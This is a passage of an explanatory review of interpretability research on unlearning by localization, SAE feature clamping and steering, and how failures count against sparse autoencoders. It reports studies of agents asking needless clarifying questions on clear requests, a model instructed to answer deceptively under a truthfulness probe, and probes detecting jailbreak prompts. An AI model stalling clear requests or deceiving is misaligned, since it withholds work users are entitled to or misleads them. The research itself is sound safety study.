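The true location gave no detectable advantage. The team compared the two regions using four losses, two models and two measures, and the smallest of the 16 p-values was 0.31. The average gap between the regions was at most 0.018 on one measure, which summarises the trade-off between forgetting and retention on a scale from 0 to 1. Each comparison used only five random seeds, so the team could have missed a small advantage, but a large one is unlikely.

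Lee and colleagues then tested whether the losses were the problem, since most depend only on the model's final answers. They replaced the loss with one that trained each layer's MLP output to match that of a model that had never seen the forget set. The random vectors could reproduce those outputs about as well as the planted vectors could. An MLP block's output is a weighted sum of its value vectors, so some vectors can offset what others contribute.

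When Lee and colleagues changed only the random vectors, the planted ones stayed frozen and still held everything that training had put into them, but the model's answers were as clean as after unlearning in the right place. This directly shows that clean answers don't imply erased weights. The experiment also can't rule out an advantage for the true location that appears only later, because they did not test whether the knowledge came back.

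### Where to find it and where to change it

Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Storage Is Not Strategy*, asked whether the place that stores a fact is the better place to remove it. They planted synthetic facts in Qwen2.5-7B, either in a selection of the model's own weights or in a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter, which leaves a weight matrix unchanged and trains two thin matrices whose product the model adds to it.

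A localization score distinguished the two kinds of storage with an AUROC of 0.981, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The team then unlearned each of 36 facts in both places, using the same loss, data and number of steps, and about 6 million trainable weights each time. Unlearning a fact where it was stored worked better for only 17 of the 36.

The better place to unlearn a fact was extremely predictable, because LoRA gave the better result for 35 of the 36 facts, wherever they were stored. If half the facts were stored in each place, as the team's 18 matched pairs suggest, the rule "unlearn it where it is stored" could be right only about half the time, even with a perfect locator. Its 17 correct choices would then be 17 of the 18 facts stored in LoRA and none of the 18 stored in the model's own weights.

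The experiment mainly shows that, under these settings, updating LoRA worked better than updating ordinary weights. The two respond differently to training, and LoRA may simply have made faster progress in the same number of steps. If storage mattered, LoRA's lead should be larger for facts stored in LoRA than for the others, but the paper does not report the two groups separately. The storage score correlated only weakly with LoRA's lead (−0.23), so it can't explain much of that lead.

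### How both results can hold

The oracle's success in LACUNA suggests that the true location is a good place to unlearn. The result from Qian and colleagues is that another place can be better. These are compatible, since a good place need not be the best one. The studies also measured different things and kept different things fixed:

| Study | Comparison | Same loss? | Same number of trainable weights? | Tested for relearning? |
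|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boglioni and colleagues | True location against three other methods | No | No | Yes |
| Lee and colleagues | True location against a random one | Yes | Yes | No |
| Qian and colleagues | LoRA against the model's own weights | Yes | Yes, roughly | No |

None of them compared the true location with a random one of equal size, under the same loss, and then tested for relearning. LACUNA's models and masks are public, so another group could do this by running gradient difference once on each location. If relearning recovered less knowledge with the true mask, location would matter for lasting removal even though it makes little difference to the model's answers right after unlearning. If relearning recovered the same amount with both masks, the oracle's advantage would have to come from its loss or from training fewer weights.

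Qian and colleagues give another argument for distinguishing where knowledge is stored from where it is best to intervene. They selected weights by the predicted effect of the unlearning update, first for SimNPO and then for NPO, a closely related loss, and the two selections overlapped by only about 14%. Selecting weights by where the knowledge is stored would have given the same set for both, because the knowledge is in the same place before either method starts.

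They also ran ten ways of choosing weights on LACUNA's larger model. Random choice came ninth with the NPO loss and last with the SimNPO loss, although it had beaten seven of the other nine with both losses on a dataset of invented authors. All ten methods chose whole columns of MLP matrices, and each column contains about the same share of planted weights, so the methods that beat random choice on LACUNA's model can't have done so by finding more of the planted weights. Training may have changed the planted weights more in some columns than in others, or some columns may be more useful for unlearning.

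### Choosing a stage instead of individual weights

The most encouraging result for localization comes from Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*. They distinguish between lookup, in which MLP blocks retrieve a fact, and extraction, in which later components carry it to the answer. Because causal tracing measures effects on the output, they expected it to select mainly extraction components. Editing those would leave the fact available to any other route to the answer.

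They tested this on athletes and their sports in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. To find the lookup stage, they trained probes to read an athlete's sport at each layer and chose the MLP layers where accuracy rose fastest. They then trained the models to give a wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes. They used the same loss for every location and the same number of trainable weights for the lookup layers, the traced components and a random selection.

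Edits to the lookup layers were harder to undo. Retraining the models on the true sports of half the athletes recovered about 20% of the lost accuracy on the other half, compared with up to 63% after edits guided by causal tracing. The new answers also carried over to multiple-choice questions more often than after edits to the other locations, by more than 40 points.

Probe results support the same conclusion. After edits guided by causal tracing, probes could still decode the original sport from the early layers almost perfectly. This evidence is weaker because the team had used similar probes to choose the lookup layers. The relearning result doesn't have that problem, but it comes from one task. On the other tasks, the models relearned the facts either too easily or not at all, regardless of which components the team had trained.

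Guo and colleagues define location differently from Lee and colleagues, who found no benefit from the true location. Lee's team drew both of their regions at random from the whole model, so each region included about a tenth of the value vectors in the lookup layers, wherever those layers are. Their result suggests that within such a mixture, it doesn't matter much which vectors an update uses. Guo and colleagues found that the stage of processing matters. These findings would both be true if an update must stop the fact from entering the residual stream, and many different sets of weights in the right layers can do that.

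On this account, the negative result of Hase and colleagues on causal tracing and editing counts against only one kind of localization. Guo's team make the same point, and their relearning results support it.

### Unlearning by clamping features

Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, tried to remove knowledge of hazardous biology by clamping SAE features. They started with 1,273 multiple-choice questions on knowledge relevant to biological weapons and kept only those that a model answered correctly in all 24 orderings of the four options, to exclude lucky guesses. This left 172 questions for Gemma-2b-it, a small Google model.

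One feature was active on text about natural selection and mutation. Setting it to zero had no noticeable effect on the model's answer to a question about antibiotic resistance in bats, which it still got right with a probability above 0.99. Clamping the feature to −5 did little more. At about −20, the model chose a wrong answer with the same confidence, and its predictions of ordinary web text barely got worse. Changing randomly chosen features either had no such effect or caused much more damage.

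Setting the feature to zero had no effect, which could mean that the feature is redundant or that it is irrelevant. The result at −20 doesn't settle which is right. A team that had tried only zero might have decided that the feature was irrelevant.

Clamping many features at once removed more knowledge, but with side effects. In Gemma-2-2b-it, it could reach a level of unlearning similar to that of RMU, a fine-tuning method that disrupts the model's activations when it reads hazardous text. Clamping reduced accuracy on unrelated multiple-choice questions more than RMU did, but it harmed the prediction of web text less. Farrell and colleagues concluded that either SAEs or the way of intervening would have to improve a great deal.

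Their best control separated a feature's two roles in this method, detecting biology and supplying the direction in which to push. The team kept the real features as detectors but pushed in random directions. This worked much worse in Gemma-2-2b-it, so the directions mattered there. It worked just as well in Gemma-2b-it, where it seems that the features were needed only as detectors and that any large disturbance would have worked. The success in that model is therefore poor evidence that the features' directions represent biological knowledge.

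Later work attributes the side effects in large part to the clamp. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025) criticises Farrell and colleagues for applying a fixed value regardless of context and for choosing features only by how often they are active. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) changed the clamping procedure, and its method preserved harmless knowledge better than both the original method and RMU. If a different clamp avoids the side effects, using SAE features does not inevitably cause them.

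Clamping does not change the model's weights, so even a complete success would not have erased anything. Clamping may be enough for a company that offers a model only through its own servers, but not for a model that anyone can download.

### Locations that go out of date

A map of a model's components that is accurate at first may be wrong by the end of training. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked circuits, the sets of components and connections that account for a model's performance on a task, while fine-tuning two models. The circuits shifted even for tasks the models had already mastered. Attention components shifted much more than MLP components.

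In an arithmetic task, training only the 800 components that the team had located beforehand worked better than training the whole model. But training 800 random components worked about as well as training the located ones. Results improved when the team instead used components located after a full training run. This supports the idea that the original locations had gone out of date, but it isn't a practical method, because the team would have to finish training the model to find out which components to train.

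Unlearning hazardous biology worked slightly better when it targeted the located components than when it targeted random ones. With the located components, the model got 73.6% of the hazardous questions wrong and 45.7% of the retained questions right, compared with 71.6% and 44.1% with random components. Chen and colleagues call the success of localization on such tasks an "illusion of effectiveness", since it depends on MLP circuits changing slowly. That seems too harsh, because if localization stays roughly accurate for factual knowledge, it is usable for that purpose. The small size of the advantage is a better reason to doubt the success.

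Qian and colleagues tested a partial remedy by reconsidering the chosen weights at step 160 of 200 and replacing up to a tenth of them. With gradient difference on LACUNA, this raised the average score from 102.46 to 102.63. An outdated choice of weights can't have lowered the score much there, unless the revision came too late or was too small to fix it.

### Knowledge that shares its weights

Side effects may also arise from entanglement, where the unwanted knowledge and the rest of the model's knowledge rely on the same structure. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, tested this by training six small models on English Wikipedia. For a share of the training, biology articles could change only one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP units in each layer. That share ranged from none in the first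 model to all in the sixth. The larger it was, the less the model's final-layer activations for biology overlapped with those for other topics.

The team then applied three unlearning methods to every model without specifying where the biology knowledge was stored. At the same level of forgetting, the most entangled model lost about four times as much performance on other topics as the least entangled models under two of the methods. Under the third, it lost only 1.3 times as much, and the margins of error overlapped.

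The data and the unlearning methods were the same throughout, so the difference must come from the models. It is less certain that entanglement caused it, because the special training both reduces entanglement and localizes biology knowledge in a few components. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that they could not change entanglement alone.

Entanglement would also explain part of the difference between LACUNA and the study by Lee and colleagues. In LACUNA, the details to forget and the details to keep have separate weights. Lee's team first trained the whole model on the material to keep, so the planted vectors already held some of it. Even a perfect mask would therefore cover weights that hold both the material to forget and the material to keep.

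### What each failure counts against

A few of these results count against a particular map. The clearest case is causal tracing in the experiments on athletes, where the original sport stayed readable in early layers and often came back. The results from Lee and colleagues are less clear evidence against a map. In both of their models, random vectors gave better results than the vectors chosen by three published locators. But in their controlled experiment, even the true region had no advantage over random vectors, so a perfect map would probably have tied with random choice at best. The locators may have done worse than random because they favoured vectors that are also important for the knowledge the model should keep.

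Other failures are evidence against the update rule. Zeroing the feature for natural selection had no effect, but clamping it to a strongly negative value changed the answer, and new clamping procedures reduced the side effects. AlphaEdit's poor result in LACUNA is another example. More aggressive edits made the model lose the details it should keep almost as fast as those it should forget, because the questions about both had the same format.

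The experiments by Lee's and Qian's teams count against a different assumption, that knowledge is best removed where it is stored. Both teams knew where it was stored, so an error in locating it can't explain their results. A poor choice of loss function probably doesn't explain Lee's results either, because they were the same under every loss the team tried. Qian's team used only one loss in their controlled experiment, so their evidence is weaker.

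Experiments with planted knowledge can't count against the idea that knowledge has a location, because the researchers chose the location. Evidence on that question has to come from models trained without such restrictions, and there is little of it here. The shifting circuits show that a location can change, but they don't show that knowledge lacks one. LACUNA's team could not get their models to memorize the personal details reliably with random masks covering 1% or 2% of the weights, even though 1% of the larger model is still tens of millions of weights for 200 people. This is only weak evidence that models don't normally store such facts in so small a fraction of their weights, because randomly selected weights may be much harder to use than the ones training would otherwise settle on.

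Boglioni and colleagues accept that ordinary models may not store memorized data very locally. For sensitive data, they suggest confining what a model memorizes to chosen weights during training, so that nobody has to search for it afterwards.

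## What does failed steering or clamping show about a feature?

When Farrell and colleagues clamped biology features in Gemma-2b-it, random directions worked as well as the features' own, provided they were applied only when the real features were active. This can happen because an SAE's encoder determines when a feature is active, while its decoder supplies the vector that researchers add when they steer. A feature's name usually describes only when it is active, so a feature can have the right name and still fail to steer. When steering fails, the cause may be a wrong name, a poor choice of feature, a wrong direction, or a mistaken belief that the model uses the concept at all.

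### Detecting a concept and driving the output

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish input features, which track patterns in the text a model reads, from output features, which have an understandable effect on what it writes. To tell them apart, they pass a feature's decoder vector straight through the model's final output step and list the 20 tokens it favours most. The input score is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that appear on this list. For the output score, they amplify the feature strongly while the model reads the neutral words "In my experience," and take the listed token that the model ranks highest. If *p* is that token's probability, *r* its rank and |V| the size of the vocabulary, then

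output score = (1 − *r*/|V|) × *p* with the feature amplified, minus the same quantity without it

One feature in layer 8 of a Gemma 2 model is active on the word "primary". Its input score is 0.82 and its output score is 0.000005. Amplifying it strongly made the model mostly repeat "school". The label is correct, but to later layers the feature indicates that the model has just read "primary", and the natural continuation is "school". A feature in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Its top tokens are all forms of "hair", and steering with it at a suitable strength produced a sentence about a girl in a crowd with messy hair.

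The team sampled 100 features from every layer of two Gemma 2 models. Input scores were high in the first half of each model, output scores were high in the last third, and few features scored high on both. Even those few could steer the model oddly; for example, amplifying a feature for "contact" made it write "lenses".

### A benchmark that SAE features lost

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared SAE steering with simpler methods on a large scale. They used Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, two layers in each, and 500 concepts per layer, which they took from published labels of SAE features. The steered model answered ordinary instructions, and another language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept (C), following the instruction (I) and fluency (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

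score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

The score is zero if any of its three components is zero. For each concept, the team chose the best of 14 strengths on half the instructions and scored it on the other half, so a poor result is unlikely to come from a badly chosen strength. They also measured how well most of the methods detect a concept in text, where 0.5 is chance.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
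|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the concept's label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature that best detects the concept | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

An average score of 0.165 means that at least 83% of the SAE-steered answers got a zero on at least one of the three marks. The marks are whole numbers, so any answer without a zero scores at least 1 overall.

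The detection column shows that poor detection does not explain the SAE's weak steering. When Wu and colleagues replaced the labelled feature with the one that best detected the concept, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering got slightly worse. The linear probe was among the best detectors, yet it steered worse than the SAE. ReFT-r1 also steers by adding a single vector and scored much higher, so the SAE's failure was not a general limit of steering with one direction.

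### The choice of feature

The obvious conclusion, that SAEs are a poor tool for steering, depends on the assumption that the feature labeled with a concept makes the model write about that concept. Wu and colleagues had considered that they might have the wrong features, so they tried the features that best detected each concept. That check could not expose the problem Arad and colleagues had in mind, because it selected features by how they respond to input rather than by their effect on output.

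Arad and colleagues repeated the benchmark on the larger model and kept only features with an output score of at least 0.1:

| Layer | SAE score in AxBench | Rerun, all features | Rerun, high output scores only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.191 | 0.293 | 0.546 |
| 31 | 0.140 | 0.387 | 0.470 |

They describe this as a nearly threefold improvement over AxBench, but filtering explains only part of it. The filter produced about 71% of the gain at layer 20 but only 25% at layer 31, where the rest appeared in the rerun before any filtering. They suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge may account for the gap.

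The new averages also cover only the concepts whose features passed the filter, whereas the competing methods' scores cover all the concepts. Some of the remaining concepts may be easier for every method. If a concept's feature fails the filter, someone who wants to steer towards that concept learns not to use the feature, but doesn't get a better one.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) provide cleaner evidence in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* by comparing selected and unselected features within the same experiment. They trained 90 SAEs on three models. Selecting features by output score raised the average steering score from 0.142 to 0.255 on Gemma-2-9B, from 0.133 to 0.233 on Gemma-2-2B and from 0.171 to 0.292 on Qwen-2.5-3B. The averages after selection also leave out the rejected features, but differences between separate runs can't explain the gain.

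An output score comes from a tiny steering experiment on one prompt, so it isn't surprising that it predicts success in a larger experiment. It is still a useful check, since it takes only one extra run of the model per feature. It also shows how weak the auxiliary assumption that the chosen feature was suitable for steering was. About 60% of the features that Arad and colleagues sampled across all layers had an output score below 0.01. If the chance of having picked a suitable feature was therefore 0.40, and the other figures from the earlier illustrative calculation stay the same, a failure lowers confidence in the choice of feature from 0.40 to 0.19. Confidence that the SAE has isolated the concept in a usable form falls only from 0.70 to 0.60.

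The practical verdict barely changes, because prompting scored 1.075 at layer 20, about twice as much as the selected features.

A concept may also be spread over several features. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing the features with the strongest statistical link to a behaviour is not the best selection method. Features that point in nearly the same direction as a probe for the behaviour tend to steer about equally well, so the paper suggests adding these neighbours to the selection. If one of these features fails alone, the failure is weak evidence about the group.

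### The label

Wang and colleagues trained 90 SAEs to test whether more interpretable features steer better. To score interpretability, they had a language model describe a feature from examples and then use that description to predict which other texts activate the feature. The rank correlation between the interpretability and steering scores across the SAEs was 0.298. If there were no ties, the more interpretable SAE in a pair would also be better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

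We would expect a weak link, because the score measures only whether the label predicts the feature's activity. But the study compares averages for whole SAEs, so it can't show whether well-labelled features within one SAE steer better than badly labelled ones.

The team then selected features by how much amplifying them changed the probability of the model's most likely next token. The correlation fell to 0.082, which they describe as vanishing. The evidence for a real drop is weak because the 95% intervals overlap (0.16 to 0.42 before selection and −0.06 to 0.22 after). They also tried several groups of features for each SAE and kept the one that steered best, which adds noise to the second correlation and probably makes their selection method look better than it is.

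A feature's label can cause a steering failure. If a feature makes a model write about baseball but its label is "words before a full stop", the judge will look for the wrong thing. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced the published labels with tags that people had given their own posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. For each post, they measured the share of tokens on which a feature was active, and they matched features to the tags those features predicted best. On several sites, steering towards the new labels came close to the LoRA score from AxBench, though prompting was still better.

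Prompting also improved with the new labels, so they probably described easier concepts. But easier concepts alone don't explain why the gap between steering and prompting on the concept score almost closed. The choice of features also mattered, since the features that Jørgensen and Hansen selected steered better than random ones even with their original labels.

Surprisingly, Jørgensen and Hansen could drop the output score from their selection with little loss in performance. This seems to contradict Arad and colleagues, who concluded that a feature's activity on input is a poor guide to how well it steers. One possible explanation is that a feature active through much of a post about baseball is more likely to represent the topic than one that responds to a single word. Jørgensen and Hansen could also keep only the best matches between features and tags, whereas Wu and colleagues had to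 find a feature for each concept on a fixed list.

A steering failure alone is weak evidence against a label. For example, steering with the "primary" feature works poorly at pushing the model towards "primary", even though the feature's label is correct. A better test of such a label is whether it predicts the feature's activity on new text.

### The direction

Researchers can avoid SAE labels by building a steering vector from pairs of contrasting examples, but the vector may work on average and still fail on many inputs. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) measured the effect of steering on individual examples in 40 datasets and counted those where it had the opposite of the intended effect. How well steering worked on a dataset was highly correlated between models, so the problem lies partly in the datasets and the behaviours they define. The paper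 concludes that more reliable steering needs better data, better ways to extract vectors, or larger changes to the models.

*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) tested vectors made with several kinds of prompt. All of them raised the average score for the intended answer, but 29% to 43% of examples shifted in the opposite direction. A vector with no systematic effect should shift about half of the examples the wrong way, and roughly half did shift that way in the six least steerable datasets.

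A lack of training examples does not seem to be the main reason steering vectors are unreliable. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that in most of 36 datasets, a vector from about 150 pairs of examples has a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one from 500 pairs. More data would therefore give almost the same vector.

Agreement between the individual pairs predicts reliability better. Each pair gives its own difference in activations, and the steering vector is the average of these differences. If the differences have equal length and an average cosine similarity of *c* with one another, then in a large sample their average similarity to the steering vector is about √*c*. With *c* = 0.04, this is only 0.2, so the steering vector, though precisely estimated, suits few of the inputs. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language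 Models* found that greater agreement between the differences predicts a larger effect and fewer reversals.

When steering has the opposite of its intended effect on some inputs, that is evidence against the assumption that a single fixed direction changes the behaviour in the same way on every input. It is weaker evidence that the model lacks the concept, because the model may represent the concept differently in different contexts. These reversals could also mean that the dataset groups several behaviours under one name.

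Even a direction that detects a decision almost perfectly may be a poor choice for changing it. Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, studied AI agents that ask needless questions. For example, a user says "Ship the Sam draft now" and the agent asks which draft, though only one is addressed to Sam. In Gemma-2-2b, a probe could tell from the activations whether the agent was about to ask. The researchers then moved the activation along the probe's direction to its average value in cases where the agent acted. This stopped 9 of 76 needless questions. The same procedure stopped all 76 when they used a direction built from the difference between two system prompts, one telling the agent always to ask and the other never to ask.

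The team also clamped the ten SAE features that together predicted the decision about as well as the probe. This stopped only 7 of 78 needless questions. The SAE was probably not the main problem, because steering along the probe's own direction had done little better at the comparable dose.

### Features that a probe weights heavily

A probe's direction is a mixture of many SAE features, and the ones that contribute most to its reading need not be the ones that affect the model's answer. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Decodability is Not Causality*, using a truthfulness probe on Gemma-2-9B. They told the model to answer factual questions deceptively with "True" or "False" and ranked 16,384 SAE features in two ways. One ranking was by how closely a feature's decoder vector aligned with the probe, and the other was by the gradient, which estimates how much a small change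 in the feature would shift the model's preference between the two words. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

The team then ablated groups of features. Removing features that were high in both rankings reversed 13% of the answers with 16 features and 27% with 54. Removing the same number of features that were high only in the probe's ranking reversed 6%, and removing random features reversed 1%. Removing the probe-only features changed the probe's reading much more than removing the shared ones did, so the ablation had worked but had changed something that mattered less to the answer.

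The gap was narrower when the team chose features on half the statements and tested them on the other half. Shared features then reversed 12.2% of the answers and probe-only features 8.5%. The title also overstates the separation between reading and driving, because the probe direction does affect behaviour. Removing the whole direction reversed 18.1% of answers, and sixteen features chosen using both their alignment with the probe and their activity reversed 17.6%. The experiment is therefore mainly evidence against choosing features by alignment alone, which ignores whether a feature is active.

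The changed answers raise a separate doubt about the label. In a test on 800 statements, ablating the shared features turned 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, so the model did not become more honest. These results are consistent with features that represent truth, but also with features that simply favour the word "True".

### A correlate that was not a cause

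In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) looked for features that explain why GPT-2 small sometimes gives the wrong name in sentences such as "John gave a drink to". Among 300 prompts, the strongest correlate of failure was a layer-8 feature labelled as relating to cryptographic keys. It was active almost only when the object in the sentence was "the keys". The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts with that object, compared with 19 of the other 255.

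Moghadasi and Ghaderi first suspected that the feature was causing the model to give wrong names, in which case ablating it should have restored the right ones. With the feature ablated, the model answered 2 of 45 prompts correctly, down from 3. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the hypothesis, that this one feature causes the failures at layer 8. They leave three explanations open: the damage may already have happened by that layer, several features may share the effect, or the right place to intervene may be earlier.

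They also repeated the search on five samples of prompts, using the same SAE each time. The suspected feature ranked first in only one of them. The ten strongest features in the original sample had very similar effect sizes, from 2.93 down to 2.66, so small differences between samples could easily reorder them. Many of them may also respond to the same word. The instability is a reason not to single out one feature, but the ten together may still have an effect, which ablating them all at once would test.

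The effect of the word "keys" is much better established than the effect of the feature. A program picked the objects at random, so comparing "the keys" with other objects was close to a randomized experiment. The failure rate for "the keys" was between 75% and 93% in all five samples.

### When steering succeeds without revealing the mechanism

A feature can also steer well without being part of how the model normally produces the behaviour. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) re-examined an SAE feature in Gemma 2 2B that is more active on unfamiliar names. Earlier researchers had shown that steering with it makes the model decline to answer. Che and Li confirmed this on 400 questions, with steering raising the rate of declining from 33% to 79%.

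They then changed the feature only at the last token of the name. Setting it to the value reached in the published steering, which is above any value seen in unedited runs, raised the rate by 12 points. Setting it near the top of its natural range raised the rate by 1.5 points, with a margin of error that included zero. The 1.5-point increase should be compared with the 12-point increase, not with the effect of the original steering, which also changed later tokens.

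To measure what natural values do, Che and Li matched questions about known and unknown names and swapped the feature's value between them. Let *Y* be the rate at which the model declines to answer:

installation = [*Y*(known name, value from unknown) − *Y*(known name)] / [*Y*(unknown name) − *Y*(known name)]

removal = [*Y*(unknown name) − *Y*(unknown name, value from known)] / [*Y*(unknown name) − *Y*(known name)]

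A value of 1 means that the swap reproduces or eliminates the whole natural difference. They ran the same test on directions built from average activations and on a set of grammar features, for which the behaviour was a preference for "is" over "are".

| What they swapped | Installation | Removal |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown-name SAE feature, Gemma | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Known-name SAE feature, Gemma | 0.05 | 0.20 |
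| Average-difference direction, Gemma | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Average-difference direction, Llama | 0.89 | 0.07 |
| 147 grammar SAE features, Pythia | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The grammar features show that SAE features can pass both tests, though Pythia is a tiny model and the set of features was large. In another positive control, setting a refusal direction to a natural value raised refusals by 29 points, so the method can detect effects within the normal range. The results for the two single features are less certain than they appear in the table, because all four margins of error included zero.

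The Gemma direction matters most for interpreting a steering failure. Installing it reproduced only about a quarter of the natural difference, which a team might report as failed steering, but removing it eliminated 61%, so the model did depend on it. This would happen if the model declined to answer only when an unfamiliar name and some other signal were both present. Removing either one would then stop the model from declining, but adding only one would not be enough to make it decline. The Llama direction shows the opposite pattern, which would arise if either of two signals were enough, or if later layers compensated for the removal.

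The effect of an intervention also depends on how researchers write a value into the model. For the grammar features, Che and Li compared simple addition along the decoder vectors with a method that made the SAE read back almost exactly the requested values. The more exact method reproduced less of the behaviour, with an installation score of 0.80 compared with 0.95 for simple addition. Later layers receive the residual stream, not the SAE's reading of it, so a clamp can hit its target value and still be the less faithful intervention.

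### The concept

A failure with one feature is weakest as evidence about whether the concept plays a role in the model's behaviour. Che and Li, for example, asked a model the same questions using common and rare names for the same thing, such as "Battlefield Play4Free" and "BFP4F". Accuracy was 11.2 points higher with the common name. Copying the entire residual stream at the name's last token from the common-name prompt into the rare-name prompt recovered 10.6 points. Copying only the value of the known-name feature lowered accuracy by 0.2 points. The information that helped the model was at that location, but this feature did not carry enough of it to improve accuracy.

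Zavattari and colleagues came closer to testing a concept. They suspected that their agents asked needless questions because they wrongly represented clear requests as ambiguous. But in four of the five models, probes of the activations indicated a clear request even when the agent asked. The team then set the ambiguity direction to "clear" in Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2b, which stopped at most 1 of 74 needless questions in Qwen and none of 76 in Gemma. Pushing the direction to "ambiguous" when the agent would have acted produced a question in 0 of 13 and 1 of 12 cases.

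The team had evidence that the method could work. Moving the same token's activation along the probe's direction for the decision, well past the average for acting, stopped 97% of the needless questions in Qwen and 83% in Gemma. But the null result applies only to one token. The models might have already used information about ambiguity at earlier tokens, which the edit could not affect.

The agents' behaviour without intervention makes the null result more believable. Qwen asked a question on 84% of clear requests and about 92% of ambiguous ones, so ambiguity made little difference to whether it asked.

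## When do repeated failures count against the tool itself?

One failed steering experiment is weak evidence against the SAE that supplied the feature, because the team may have picked the wrong feature or the wrong strength. But by the spring of 2025, simpler methods had outperformed SAEs at steering, unlearning and detecting concepts. Each failure might have a separate explanation that doesn't count against SAEs. Whether those explanations are believable together depends on how much the failures have in common and how many other results were never published.

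### How failures add up

Suppose a team puts a probability of 0.60 on T, the claim that a tool finds features that models use. Suppose also that a project relying on the tool fails with a probability of 0.5 if T is true and 0.8 if T is false. The likelihood ratio for a failure is then 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625, and *n* independent failures give

P(T | *n* failures) / P(¬T | *n* failures) = 0.625ⁿ × (0.60 / 0.40)

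One failure lowers the probability of T to about 0.48, which is little reason to stop, but five lower it to about 0.13.

Five failures are seldom five independent pieces of evidence, though. If every team downloaded the same SAE and its makers had trained it badly, that one fault could explain all five results. Statisticians have a formula for averages of correlated measurements that gives a rough idea of how much this matters. If each pair of results has a correlation of ρ, then *n* results carry about as much information as

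*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. At ρ = 0.375, five failures count as two, and the probability of T falls only to about 0.37. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of failures would count as fewer than three, and the probability would never fall below about 0.30. A sixth failure with the same SAE is therefore worth much less than one with a different SAE, model and task.

The best-known failures of SAEs involve the same family of models and some of the same researchers. The AxBench steering benchmark, the attempt by Farrell and colleagues to make a model unlearn biology, and two probing studies from early 2025 all used Google's Gemma models. The two probing studies worked at the same layer of two versions of the same model. They also share two authors, and one of the studies shares an author with the unlearning study. People who work together tend to make the same choices,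 so their results can be wrong for the same reasons. However, several of these researchers had spent years developing SAEs, so they had little reason to bias the tests against them.

### Failures that nobody publishes

The calculation also assumes that the team sees every result. Suppose T is false, and ten projects produce eight failures and two successes, as expected. A success has a likelihood ratio of 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5, and the full record would lower the probability of T from 0.60 to 0.18. Now suppose the teams publish both successes but only two of the failures. A reader who treats the published record as complete will raise the probability to 0.79. If the reader knew that ten projects had started and that teams publish every success, they could infer the six missing failures and arrive at 0.18.

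Selective reporting can also happen within a single project. If a team makes three independent attempts, with different features or settings, and reports only the best, a useless tool will produce a "success" 49% of the time instead of 20%, and a good tool 88% of the time instead of 50%. The likelihood ratio therefore falls from 2.5 to 1.8. A weak baseline has a similar effect, because it makes success easier whether or not the tool works.

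In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) noted that they knew of only two studies in which SAEs had failed to help with a practical task. They listed three in which SAEs had helped, but each examined a single example, and the comparisons varied in rigour. Perhaps teams had left their failures unpublished, or perhaps hardly anyone had tried SAEs on practical tasks. Without a count of abandoned projects, an outsider can't tell which. The publication bias may also reverse once a tool goes out of fashion, when a failure becomes easier to publish than a modest success.

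### A test that SAEs should have passed

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported how well SAEs helped detect harmful requests to a chatbot, a task people care about for reasons unrelated to interpretability. Some of these requests included a jailbreak, text meant to get around a model's safety training. Using Gemma 2 9B, the team compared an ordinary linear probe with probes that could use only a few SAE features. They trained the probes on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. Some prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

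The team expected the SAE probes to do better on the unfamiliar prompts. A linear probe can use anything in the activations, including accidental differences between the harmful and harmless training examples. A probe limited to a handful of meaningful features should pick up fewer of these differences.

The linear probe did better instead, scoring 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts, where 0.5 is chance. A probe with a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. Probes with about 20 features could, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar prompts. The team suspected that their SAEs had been trained on too little real chat data. Training them further on chat data closed about half of the gap.

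This was a probing test rather than an intervention because nobody changed the model. A model could use every feature in the dictionary even if none of them corresponded to harmful intent, so the result is only indirect evidence about T.

Smith and colleagues list several explanations for the result. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would underperform. The SAEs may have learned the relevant concepts poorly, or missed some of them. Or they may represent accidental patterns just as well as real signs of harm, so limiting a probe to a few features would not stop it from relying on those patterns. The team guesses that several of these explanations are true.

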